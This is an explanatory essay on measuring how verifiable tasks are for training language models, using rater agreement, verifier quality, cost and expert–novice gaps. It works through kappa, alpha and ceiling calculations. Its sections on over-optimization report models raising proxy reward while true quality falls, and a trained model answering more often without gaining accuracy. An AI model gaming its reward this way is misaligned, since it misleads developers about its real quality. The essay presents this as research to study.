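# Measuring how verifiable a task is through agreement, cost and resolution delay

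## What it means for a task to be verifiable, and why training depends on it

A task is verifiable to the extent that a person or a program can tell good answers from bad ones reliably, cheaply and soon. Long division is verifiable because anyone with a calculator can check a result in seconds. Advice on whether to change careers is much less so, since two sensible advisers may disagree and events may never show which of them was right. Verifiability matters in artificial intelligence because developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, partly by scoring their attempts at tasks and adjusting them towards the attempts that scored well. The model gets better at whatever earns high scores, so its answers improve only to the extent that the scores reflect their quality.

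A verifier is anything that scores an answer, whether a program, a person or a second model. A model's training signal is the scores or labels it learns from. A verifiability index is a number meant to show how reliably, cheaply or quickly people or programs can check a task's answers. Such indices mostly use four kinds of data: how often independent raters agree, how much novices' judgments differ from experts', how much checking an answer costs compared with producing it, and how long it takes for the correct answer to become known.

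### Five tasks

Tasks vary widely in how easily they can be verified. A competition maths problem asks for a single number, which a program can compare with an answer key. A coding task asks for a function or a fix, and a test suite runs the code and records which tests pass. Both are easy to check only because somebody prepared the answer key or the tests beforehand. The AI researcher Jason Wei argues in his essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* that an answer key, or a set of test cases with good coverage, makes a tedious check trivial.

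A medical question, such as what to do about a child's fever, has no answer key. Graders instead use a rubric, a list of criteria such as "names the warning signs that call for an emergency visit", and a person or a model marks each one. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a general version of this method, judged by a model, for tasks that lack an exact checker. The model judges each criterion separately, the method averages several samples of its judgment, and an answer that meets some of the criteria gets partial credit.

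A forecast that gives the probability of some event happening by the end of next year is about as simple to check as the maths problem, but nobody can check it until that year is over. Wei's example of a slow check is a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to evaluate. A short story never gets an answer key, and readers rank stories differently. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally that judging creative work is still easier than producing it, because the writer must search for something both good and new, while the reader only has to judge what is already there. That may well hold for one reader, but it doesn't make two readers agree.

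### How a score becomes a training signal

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for training in which a program checks each answer and the result of the check is the reward.

1. The training software draws a prompt from a pool. Theirs held 29,946: 7,473 school-level word problems, 7,500 competition maths problems, and 14,973 instructions with constraints that a program can check.
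2. The model writes an answer. It picks its words at random, weighted by the probabilities it assigns to them, so repeated attempts at one prompt come out differently.
3. The verifier scores the answer. For the word problems a short program extracts the final number and compares it with the key. A match earns 10 and anything else earns 0.
4. An update rule adjusts the model's parameters so that answers like the high scorers become more probable and answers like the low scorers become less so.

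Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one problem, and the two right answers score 10 while the six wrong ones score 0. The average reward is 2.5, so the right answers are 7.5 above it and the wrong ones 2.5 below. Several common algorithms compare each attempt with its group's average, so their updates make the two right attempts more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. This calculation uses only the scores, so a muddled derivation that reaches the right number is reinforced as much as a sound one.

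Developers usually add a brake. Lambert and colleagues maximized

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,v(x,y)\,] - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $v$ is the verifier's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model $\pi$ has drifted from the model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ it started as, and $\lambda$ sets the price of drifting. Their model with 8 billion parameters rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on a test of school word problems and from 42.0% to 43.7% on competition problems. The 70-billion version stayed at 93.5% on the word problems, where little room remained.

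Nobody can write that short checking program for a short story. There, developers put a reward model in its place: a model trained on human or AI judgments to score answers. Raters look at two answers and pick the better one, and the reward model learns scores that would make those picks likely. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, is that a rater prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ with probability

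$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_i-R_j)/b}},$$

where $R$ is an answer's underlying quality and $b$ the noisiness of the rater. With $b=1$, a lead of one point wins about 73% of comparisons and a lead of three points about 95%.

Learned rewards and program-checked rewards are hard to train on for different reasons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical treatment of the subject, attributes the difficulty with learned rewards to estimation, since raters are noisy and differ from one another. With program-checked rewards, the difficulty is search, because a model may write many answers before one earns a reward. Combining the two does not clearly help. When Lambert and colleagues added a reward model's scores to the program's verdicts on word problems, the results were noisier than with the verdicts alone.

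### Over-optimization

Over-optimization is training that keeps raising the measured reward while real quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid collecting an enormous number of human judgments, they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and tracked how the gold model scored the language model's answers.

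The gold score rose and then fell. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite, the curve was

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d),$$

with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ fitted constants. It peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and by $d = \alpha/\beta$ the whole gain has gone. Reinforcement learning gave a similar hump, $d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$. The gold model is itself only a stand-in for people, so the experiment shows how a small imitation parts from a larger one and leaves open how far either parts from a human reader.

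Gao and colleagues also worked out the effect of simple noise. If the proxy's score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true quality on average, so true quality would not be expected to fall as the proxy score rises. In their experiments it eventually did fall, so either the noise did not fit these assumptions or the proxies had systematic errors that the optimization could find. The distinction matters for any index built from average error rates, because two verifiers with the same average error can differ greatly in how easily training exploits them.

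Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, define over-optimization more strictly, as beginning only where a higher proxy reward lowers the true reward. In their theory, and in experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, the attainable gain from $M$ human comparisons grows roughly as $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, where $K$ is the divergence the developer allows. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, and so raises the attainable gain by only about 41%.

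Training on program-checked rewards can also make a model worse at other tasks. Lambert and colleagues found that as they lowered the penalty that limits how far the model drifts, its average score across all their evaluations usually dropped, even though the verifier checked for an exact match against an answer key. The key graded the maths problems correctly but didn't measure the other abilities the model was supposed to keep.

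### Wei's five criteria and Karpathy's three

Wei argues that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, which he calls verifier's law. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI and former head of AI at Tesla, gives a shorter list of requirements for the environment in which a model practises. It must be resettable, so that a new attempt can start; efficient, so that many attempts are possible; and rewardable, so that some automated process can score any attempt. Every item on both lists can be restated as a claim that a measurement could disprove.

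| Criterion | The claim | A measurement that could contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth (Wei) | Everyone agrees which answers are good | Agreement between independent raters on the same answers |
| Fast (Wei) | A check takes seconds | Time from answer to verdict |
| Scalable (Wei) | Many checks can run at once | Cost per check, and checks per hour |
| Low noise (Wei) | Verdicts follow quality | Rates of wrong answers accepted and right answers rejected, against a trusted reference |
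| Continuous reward (Wei) | Scores rank answers to one problem | Share of answer pairs that the verifier and a trusted rater put in the same order |
| Resettable (Karpathy) | Every attempt can start afresh | Difference between the starting states of two attempts |
| Efficient (Karpathy) | Many attempts are affordable | Attempts per hour or per dollar |
| Rewardable (Karpathy) | A program can score any attempt | Share of attempts that receive a verdict, and how often the verdict is right |

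Some developers already enforce part of this. *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on models that operate graphical interfaces, requires every training task to have a fixed starting state, a reference finished state, and a verifier that returns 0 for the first and 1 for the second. A verifier can pass that check and still be poor, for example if it requires the exact file name used in the reference solution. A separate stage therefore stress-tests the verifier against the instruction.

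The maths answer meets all of Wei's criteria except perhaps the last, since an answer is either right or wrong, though he notes that averaging many such verdicts gives a graded score. Code comes close if the tests are good. The forecast fails on speed and also on noise, because a 70% forecast of something that then doesn't happen may still have been the right forecast. The story fails on objective truth. For the medical answer, any doctor would mark some of the marking criteria the same way, but the marks on others depend on the doctor.

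The evidence for the law is weaker than the word "law" suggests. Wei's evidence is that most benchmarks proposed in AI are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But he also observes that benchmarks lacking the first four properties would struggle to become popular, so the sample has hardly any hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. The word "proportional" also implies a scale of verifiability, which the essay doesn't provide.

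### The task, the verifier and the difficulty

People who call a task "verifiable" may be describing the task itself, the checker they have, or how well models do on the task, and these can vary separately.

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) defines a reliability ceiling that depends only on the task. The ceiling is $R^* = I(X;Y)/H(Y)$, the share of the uncertainty about the right output $Y$ that the prompt $X$ resolves. If there are ten bits of uncertainty about the output and the prompt resolves seven, the ceiling is 0.7 for a model of any size. Formal proofs and fully specified code have a ceiling of 1. Medical diagnosis falls short of 1, but further information, such as more tests, could close the gap. Creative writing also falls short, and no further information could close its gap, because what makes the output right is partly a matter of taste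 with no fixed value. The scheme is mostly theoretical, and it captures whether a right answer exists more than whether anyone can easily recognize it. For example, "Generate an odd number", a task from *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), has infinitely many right answers and a one-line check. Majumdar handles the parallel case in code by treating all programs that pass a test suite as equivalent, which makes the measure depend on a verifier.

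Verifiers for the same task can vary widely in quality. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) had one language model write verifiers for the same tasks through seven general-purpose harnesses, the software that supplies a model with tools and instructions. On τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, they measured agreement between the resulting verdicts and the official ones using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. The values ranged from 0.16 to 0.73. Verifiers written by people have faults too. Zhang and colleagues report that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, and flagged 61.1% of them for tests that could reject valid solutions. A later audit of the cleaned-up version found that 26 of its 500 tasks had tests that accepted wrong repairs.

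A verifier can also fail without anyone noticing. Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, examined a model-based judge on their own company's platform that was supposed to mark down unbalanced training data. It returned a score of 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data, and reported no error. They recommend scoring any verifier by its correlation with a trusted reference, on a scale where a verifier that always gives the same answer gets 0. By this measure, a model judging 80 attempts at airline-booking tasks scored 0.70 against a check of the booking database.

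Difficulty is also separate from verifiability, and it depends on the model. A Sudoku is hard to solve but easy to check. *RLVE* (2025), which includes Sudoku among its training environments, reports that training with a fixed range of difficulty either saturates early or learns inefficiently, while a range that adapts to the model does better. Difficulty matters even when checking is easy because, if all eight attempts at the maths problem are wrong or all eight are right, every attempt scores exactly the average and the update favours none of them.

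*Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Sagtani and Garg, 2026) suggests that even a perfect verifier does not guarantee a useful training signal. Sagtani and Garg built 1,877 synthetic problems in diagnosing failed AI training runs, with a deterministic program that graded answers and gave partial credit, which is about as verifiable as a task gets. They first trained a model on worked demonstrations, then applied reinforcement learning against the program. The second stage added 0.22 points on familiar kinds of problem (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 on unfamiliar ones. The errors that remained after the demonstrations were mostly identical from one sample to the next, so there was rarely a better attempt to reinforce. The reinforcement learning ran for only sixty update steps, and a longer run might have gained more.

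### What an index has to predict

Developers need to know whether a signal is worth training on before they pay for the training. The test of a verifiability index is therefore whether it predicts, in advance, if training on the signal will improve real quality. That quality must be measured by a standard other than the one that supplied the reward, or the test is circular.

*Learning the Task or Learning the Verifier?* (2026) shows how to build in that second standard. In embodied tasks, where an agent acts in a physical or simulated setting, it compares a learner that could read the success criteria with one that learned only from its successes. On 16 tasks with criteria that the study considers flawed enough to rewrite, the learner that had read them succeeded 51.6% of the time, against 27.8% for the other. On nine tasks with criteria it classes as faithful, that learner had no advantage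 (80.6% against 83.3%), which suggests that part of its lead came from knowing the criteria and not the task. The study therefore judges the same attempts again under criteria rewritten to follow the instructions, so that any remaining lead reflects a gain on the task.

Without such a second look, a score can rise for reasons nobody wanted. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that one 32-billion-parameter model left 2,492 factual questions unanswered, while a version trained by reinforcement learning left 63. On the questions that both attempted, accuracy was 17.4% before training and 17.1% after, so the trained model declined to answer far less often but was no more accurate. Fine-tuning on demonstrations produced nearly the same shift, so it can't be attributed to the reward alone.

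Wang and Qi ran the predictive test directly on a small scale. They flipped a trusted verifier's verdicts at random to make verifiers of known strength, then used each to choose among eight candidate versions of an airline agent. The loss in pass rate from choosing a worse candidate grew from 0 with a perfect verifier to 0.067 with a useless one. The trend was in the expected direction, but with 20 test tasks it was not statistically distinguishable from no trend, and they estimate that settling the question would take about 220 tasks. The candidates also performed similarly, with the best beating the average by only 0.069, so even a random pick lost little.

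## Agreement between annotators and the ceiling it sets

Wang and Qi could measure how weak each of their verifiers was because they had a trusted verifier to compare it with. Nobody has such a reference for a medical answer or a short story. The usual substitute is to have several people, called annotators or raters, judge the same answers independently and to count how often their judgments match. This count is called inter-annotator agreement. It requires no answer key and little work beyond the repeated judging. It also limits how well any model can predict the raters' labels, though the limit is usually higher than the agreement figure.

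### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same label. With more than two raters, it is the average over all pairs. Suppose two doctors judge whether each of ten answers about a child's fever names the warning signs that call for an emergency visit. Both say yes to six answers and both say no to two. On the remaining two, only the first doctor says yes. Raw agreement is 8/10, or 0.8.

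Two doctors who ticked boxes at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's κ, which applies to two raters, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e},$$

where $P_o$ is the raw agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement to expect if each rater kept the same overall rate of yeses but handed them out at random. The first doctor says yes 80% of the time and the second 60%, so $P_e = 0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56$. That makes κ equal to 0.24/0.44, or 0.55.

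Fleiss' κ extends the idea to any fixed number of raters per item, who need not be the same people each time. If $n$ raters judge item $i$ and $n_{ij}$ of them choose category $j$, the share of rater pairs that match on that item is

$$P_i = \frac{\sum_j n_{ij}(n_{ij}-1)}{n(n-1)},$$

and $P_o$ is the average of $P_i$ over the items. Chance agreement now comes from the pooled labels, $P_e = \sum_j p_j^2$, where $p_j$ is the share of all labels that fall in category $j$. The doctors gave 14 yeses in 20 marks, so $P_e = 0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$ and Fleiss' κ is 0.22/0.42, or 0.52.

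Krippendorff's α starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement, and $D_e$ is the disagreement between two marks drawn at random from the pool without replacement. For the doctors, $D_o$ is 0.2 and $D_e$ is $2 \times 14 \times 6/(20 \times 19) = 0.442$, which gives α = 0.55. α can be computed when labels are missing, and on a graded scale it can count small differences as less disagreement than large ones. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) points out that when the categories have no order and no label is missing, α differs from Fleiss' κ only by a small-sample correction, which shrinks as the dataset grows.

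Now let the same doctors mark a second criterion that nearly every answer meets, such as whether the answer is in plain English.

| Criterion | Both yes | Only first yes | Only second yes | Both no | Raw agreement | Cohen's κ | Fleiss' κ | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the warning signs | 6 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Is in plain English | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.06 |

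Raw agreement is 0.80 on both criteria. On the second, though, each doctor says yes nine times out of ten, so two doctors answering at random at that rate would have an agreement of $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, slightly higher than the doctors' actual agreement.

### High agreement with a low kappa

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) had four language models judge 2,400 answers to questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each answer came with a set of legal passages, and a good answer relied on the passages or declined to answer if they lacked the evidence. The judges then graded the 1,139 answers that attempted a reply. On faithfulness, meaning whether the passages support the answer, they agreed 84.3% of the time, but chance agreement was 74.7%, so Fleiss' κ was 9.6/25.3, or 0.38. On correctness, chance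 agreement was the same, but raw agreement was about ten points higher, at 94.2%, which doubled κ to 0.77.

Chance agreement on faithfulness is high almost entirely because the judges marked 86% of the answers "fully supported", which alone contributes $0.86^2 \approx 0.74$. The κ of 0.38 may therefore reflect how few unfaithful answers this batch contained, rather than poor grading. For a training signal, however, κ is more relevant than raw agreement, because a grade that nearly every answer receives cannot teach a model which answers to prefer.

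Franzone and colleagues' next step supports this, although their headline number is reassuring. They turned the labels into pairs of a better and a worse answer. Their rule compared two answers first on whether they rightly attempted or declined, then on faithfulness, then on correctness and completeness, and stopped at the first difference. When they rebuilt the pairs from the other judges' labels, 91.7% of the 1,220 pairs kept the same order and 1.2% reversed. But 957 of the pairs were decided by attempting versus declining, where the judges agreed 99.9% of the time, and 99.8% of those pairs kept the same order. By subtraction, only about 164 of the other 263 pairs (62%) did. Most of the rest presumably became ties. So the pairs meant to teach faithfulness, correctness and completeness depended heavily on which model did the judging.

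The judges were also all language models, which may share tendencies. Franzone and colleagues say that agreement among them does not replace validation by legal experts.

### From agreement to a ceiling

Agreement between annotators is not always a ceiling on a model's performance. If two people agree on only 75% of items, a program can still agree with either of them more often than that. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, ran simulations in which a model beat the agreement between annotators, and pointed to earlier work that had found real systems doing so. The belief in a ceiling is still common. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), for example, took as its main hypothesis that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance, and compared the two across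 13 languages.

A short calculation shows why. Take an item with two possible labels, A and B, and suppose that a share $p$ of all possible raters would choose A. Two raters drawn at random both choose A with probability $p^2$ and both choose B with probability $(1-p)^2$, so they agree with probability

$$a = p^2 + (1-p)^2.$$

Now let a model predict the label that one randomly drawn rater will give. The best it can do is always name the more popular label, which is right with probability

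$$c = \max(p, 1-p).$$

If 80% of raters choose A and the rest choose B, two randomly chosen raters agree with probability $a = 0.68$, while a model that always answers A agrees with a randomly chosen rater with probability $c = 0.80$. The model does better than a second rater would because the second rater sometimes gives the minority label.

Over a whole dataset, raw agreement $A$ is the average of $a$, and the agreement ceiling $C$, the best accuracy any predictor can reach, is the average of $c$. The ceiling can't be lower than the agreement, because $a = p \cdot p + (1-p)(1-p)$ is a weighted average of $p$ and $1-p$, and a weighted average never exceeds the larger of the two. For the upper limit, solve for $c$ in terms of $a$, which gives $c = (1+\sqrt{2a-1})/2$. This curve is concave, so if items vary in how much raters agree on them, the average ceiling falls below the value of the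 curve at the average agreement. Together:

$$A \;\le\; C \;\le\; \frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

Both ends of the range are possible. Suppose agreement $A$ is 0.75. If raters are unanimous on half the items and split evenly on the other half, the best predictor scores 1 on the first half and 0.5 on the second, so the ceiling is 0.75. If 85.4% of raters choose the popular label on every item, agreement is still 0.75 but the ceiling is 0.854. The range is widest when agreement is 0.625, where the ceiling can be anywhere from 0.625 to 0.75.

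| With raw agreement of 0.75 | Half unanimous, half coin flips | 85.4% majority on every item |
|---|---|---|
| Three raters all agree | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Four raters split two against two | 0.188 | 0.094 |
| Best accuracy against one rater | 0.750 | 0.854 |
| Best accuracy against the majority vote of five | 0.750 | 0.975 |

Three raters are unanimous on a share $(3A-1)/2$ of binary items whatever the mix of items, so this share can't distinguish the two datasets. Adding a fourth rater helps because two-two splits are twice as common in the first dataset. This is a problem in practice because many datasets have only three raters per item.

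The bottom row of the table, unlike the row above it, covers scoring a model against the majority vote of several raters. Developers often score models this way, and the vote removes much of the individual raters' noise. The ceiling rises almost to 1 if every item has a clear majority, but if each rater is equally likely to choose either label on half the items, voting doesn't help on that half. An accuracy figure and a ceiling are therefore comparable only if both refer to the same kind of label.

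Sometimes raters are trying to find a true answer, such as which illness a child has. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) shows how their agreement then limits their average accuracy. Two raters agree at least as often as they are both right. If one rater being right never makes another less likely to be right, they are both right at least as often as the product of their accuracies. Averaged over all pairs, including each rater paired with themselves, this means that the average accuracy can't exceed the square root of the average agreement. Five raters who agree with each other 75% of the time have an average agreement, counting the self-pairs, of $(5 \times 1 + 20 \times 0.75)/25 = 0.8$, so their average accuracy is at most about 0.894. A model known to exceed that accuracy would be better than the average rater.

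Low agreement proves that raters are often wrong, but raters who agree closely may all be making the same mistake, as novices often do.

### Estimating the ceiling from a few raters

Computing the ceiling directly requires $p$ for every item, and three or five raters give only a rough estimate of it. Averaging the share of raters who chose the most popular label on each item overestimates the ceiling. For example, if raters are equally likely to choose either of two labels, three raters split two to one three-quarters of the time and agree unanimously otherwise. The most popular label's average share is then $0.75 \times 2/3 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.75$, while the true ceiling is 0.5. With five raters the average share is still 0.69.

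*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) measured the size of the problem on simulated data in which the lowest possible error was 0.261. The obvious estimate was too low by 0.072 with three raters per item and by 0.044 with five. The Bayesian method NSB was too high by 0.064 and 0.040, respectively. The true value lay between the two estimates in all 100 simulated datasets. A third estimator, which also uses information from other items, came within 0.003 on average, but the simulated labels were drawn from the family of distributions it assumes, so its error on real data could be larger.

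Splitting each item's raters into two groups removes one cause of inflated agreement estimates. Using the same labels to choose the most popular answer and to count its supporters inflates the result when that answer gets extra votes by chance. With two groups, the first group's labels determine the answer, and only the second group's labels score it. Because the second group had no part in the choice, its score is an unbiased estimate of how often the chosen answer will match a new rater's. Coin-flip items then score 0.5 on average, as they should.

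Splitting the labels, so that one group of raters chooses the answer and the others score it, underestimates the ceiling on average because a small first group sometimes picks the less popular label. If every item has an 85.4% majority, the true ceiling is 0.854, but the expected score is 0.75 with one or two raters choosing, 0.81 with three and 0.84 with five. With one rater choosing, the method measures raw agreement. Using the same labels for both steps overestimates the ceiling on average, so the true value lies between the two expected estimates.

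Inoshita used a split mainly to avoid comparing a classifier with a ceiling built from the same labels. The main test was on GoEmotions, a collection of online comments, each labelled by an average of 3.41 raters with 27 emotions or "neutral". With the emotions merged into seven groups, estimates of the lowest possible error ranged from 0.258 to 0.391, depending on the estimator. The classifier's error was 0.388, so it could improve by 13 percentage points under the lowest estimate and not at all under the highest. After further checks, Inoshita claimed only that at least about a third of the classifier's error is irreducible.

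### Missing context, taste and carelessness

Disagreement lowers the ceiling whatever its cause, but the cause determines whether a developer can do anything about it. Majumdar divides the gap between the reliability ceiling $R^*$ and 1, which is the uncertainty about the output $Y$ that the prompt $X$ leaves open, into two parts:

$$1 - R^* = \underbrace{\frac{I(C_r;\,Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}}_{\text{resolvable}} + \underbrace{\frac{I(C_u;\,Y \mid X, C_r)}{H(Y)}}_{\text{subjective}}.$$

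$C_r$ is information that exists but is missing from the prompt, and $C_u$ is whatever depends on taste or culture. Each $I$ is the number of bits that information would add, and $H(Y)$ is the total uncertainty in bits. In the earlier example, where the prompt resolved seven bits out of ten, suppose missing facts account for two of the remaining three and taste for one. Supplying all the facts would then raise the ceiling from 0.7 to 0.9. Majumdar proves that adding resolvable context cannot raise the ceiling by more than the resolvable part. In this scheme, a task with only a resolvable gap is "ideally verifiable", and one with any subjective gap is "unverifiable".

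The theory concerns bits of information and gives no rule for converting them into points of agreement between raters. It does suggest an experiment in which researchers add the missing facts and measure agreement again. Two doctors may rate the same advice about a fever differently because one pictures a six-year-old and the other a newborn, for whom a fever is an emergency. If the prompt states the age and the doctors then agree, that part of their disagreement was resolvable.

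Whether a disagreement is resolvable or subjective depends on what the prompt may contain. Majumdar counts a user's style preferences as resolvable, so two readers' disagreement over a short story is subjective if the prompt asks for a good story, but partly resolvable if it asks for a story that a particular reader will like. Some researchers take a similar approach, known as perspectivism, and train models to predict each rater's labels separately. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) reports that such models do worse the more a rater disagrees with the others. Each standard deviation of extra disagreement added more than 0.02 to the normalized squared error, which on a 100-point scale is more than 200 points of mean squared error. Disagreement mattered far more than having few labels from a rater, which the researchers had expected to make prediction hardest. Because these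 models are weakest on the people whose views an average would miss, the subjective gap is hard to close this way.

Majumdar's formula has no term for carelessness. A simple test for it is to have a rater label the same item twice, since differences in taste between raters can't explain a disagreement with their own earlier label. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* reports this self-agreement alongside the agreement between annotators. Self-agreement was higher in every dataset except one, which contained many poor Spanish annotations. In Albanian and Spanish, the classifier scored barely above random, yet close to the agreement between annotators. A developer who took that agreement as a ceiling might conclude that sentiment in those languages is unpredictable, when better annotators might well have raised both the agreement and the classifier's score.

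Inoshita tried to remove the effect of carelessness statistically, by assuming that each rater gives a random label some of the time. This lowered the estimated minimum error from 0.206 to 0.139 for detecting irony and from 0.173 to 0.137 for detecting offensiveness, so irony no longer looked clearly more subjective than offensiveness. But on simulated data with as few raters per item as GoEmotions has, the method estimated an average noise rate of 37.5% when the true rate was 21.2%, so some of what it removes is probably real ambiguity.

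### The form of the question

Agreement also depends on the question raters answer, even when the material stays the same. In *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), five annotators judged AI-generated videos in two ways. When they marked single videos as pass or fail on a specific quality, raw agreement was 77.3% and α was 0.49. When they compared two videos, raw agreement was 54.7% and α was 0.35. The raw figures exaggerate the difference because chance agreement, calculated from the reported Fleiss' κ values, was about 55% for pass or fail and about 30% for the comparisons. Chance agreement can't fall below 50% with only two options, so the comparisons must have offered more, presumably including ties. α is the fairer measure because it corrects for chance, and it was still higher for pass or fail.

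Lian and colleagues also cite earlier work on video ratings. One project that used a scale with several grades reported a Fleiss' κ below 0.1 in one of its trials, and another that used yes-or-no checklists reported about 89% agreement. Lian and colleagues blame the scale's poor result on the boundaries between grades, since two raters with nearly the same opinion of a video may give it a 3 and a 4. This explanation is plausible, but the two figures are different statistics. Raters who ticked yes at random 94% of the time would also agree on about 89% of items.

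Measured agreement also depends on how strictly one counts a match. *Best Practices for Machine Learning Systems* (2023) had practitioners score how much various engineering practices affect software quality. Pairs of raters gave identical scores 73.6% of the time, with a κ of 0.40. When scores one level apart also counted as agreement, the figures rose to 86.4% and 0.69. The lower figures apply if training uses the exact score as the reward, but the higher ones may be fair if training only needs to separate good answers from bad.

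A developer can thus raise agreement by asking an easier question, but that question may leave out what mattered. For example, raters would agree almost perfectly on whether a short story is under a thousand words. Lian and colleagues treat all passing videos as equally good, and they concede that failing videos differ in quality in ways their labels don't record. Pass-or-fail labels therefore lose some of the ability to rank answers to the same problem, which Wei wants from a continuous reward. The best argument for pass-or-fail labels is that the finer distinctions were mostly noise, which is more believable for a deformed hand in a video than for the quality of a story.

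### Label noise in preference datasets

Measuring agreement requires at least two labels per item. When a dataset has only one, researchers estimate label noise from the data itself. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this for five public datasets for training reward models in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They used Cleanlab, which flags labels that contradict a trained classifier's predictions.

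| Dataset | Source of labels | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language models | 118,251 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language models | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

Pan and colleagues call these estimated noise ratios, and they conclude that noise is widespread and in some datasets severe. The derivation of the ceiling helps check how literally to take these ratios. If raters flip a binary label independently with probability $\rho$, two of them agree with probability $A = (1-\rho)^2 + \rho^2$. This gives 52% agreement for HH-RLHF, where $\rho$ is 0.39, and 50.1% for SHP. (Under the same assumption, $1-2\rho$ equals $\sqrt{2A-1}$, which is J, the share of the true signal that a noisy verifier passes on.) So either the people whose preferences these two datasets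 record agreed barely more often than chance, or many of the flags mark something other than a wrong label.

The second explanation seems more likely. Pan and colleagues score each response separately, while the labels in HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses someone preferred. A mediocre response is therefore labeled good if it beat a terrible one, and an excellent response is labeled bad if it lost to a better one. A classifier that sees one response at a time will contradict many such labels, even though the person who made the comparison was right. A weak classifier would flag still more labels. The low figures don't prove quality either, because a classifier can learn a systematic error in the labels and then won't flag it.

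Even an accurate average doesn't show how the noise is distributed. Pan and colleagues stress that noise varies from item to item, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. The two datasets with an agreement of 0.75 differ in this way. If the noise is spread evenly, the majority vote of a few more raters would recover the popular label for almost every item. If it is concentrated in half of the items, a reward model learns nothing about quality from those items, and more raters would only confirm that. A developer can find out which is the case by paying several new raters to label each item in a sample of the flagged ones. Most of them will usually disagree with a mistaken label, but they will split again on an ambiguous item.

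## The gap between expert and novice judgment

New raters from the same pool can show whether a label was a slip, but they can't correct a mistake that the whole pool makes. For that, a developer needs labels from people who know the subject better and a way to compare the two groups. An expert here is someone with training or experience in the task's subject. A novice lacks that background but may still be careful and clever, like a physics professor judging questions about childhood fevers.

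Expert–expert agreement is how often two experts give the same label to the same item. Novice–novice agreement is the same measure for two novices, and expert–novice agreement is the same measure for an expert and a novice. The expert–novice gap is the average of expert–expert and novice–novice agreement, minus expert–novice agreement.

### A shared misconception

Suppose raters judge whether pieces of medical advice are safe or unsafe. Experts are right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. Novices do equally well on 70% of the items. On the other 30% they share a misconception, such as the belief that a feverish child needs extra blankets, and are wrong 95% of the time.

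Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on $0.95^2 + 0.05^2 = 90.5\%$ of items. Two novices also agree on 90.5%, because they are usually wrong together on the misconception items. An expert and a novice agree on 90.5% of the ordinary items but only $2 \times 0.95 \times 0.05 = 9.5\%$ of the misconception items, or 66.2% overall. The novices are right on 68% of items, but a developer who measured only novice–novice agreement would think their labels were as good as the experts'.

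Expert–novice agreement can't replace the other two figures, though. Novices who have no misconception but are careless, and are right 68% of the time on every item, would agree with experts at a rate of $0.95 \times 0.68 + 0.05 \times 0.32$, which is again 66.2%. They would differ from novices with a misconception in how often they agree with each other, which drops to 56.5%, and in how much a majority vote improves their accuracy.

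| Situation | Expert–expert | Novice–novice | Expert–novice | One novice is right | Majority of five novices is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices share a misconception on 30% of items | 90.5% | 90.5% | 66.2% | 68% | 70% |
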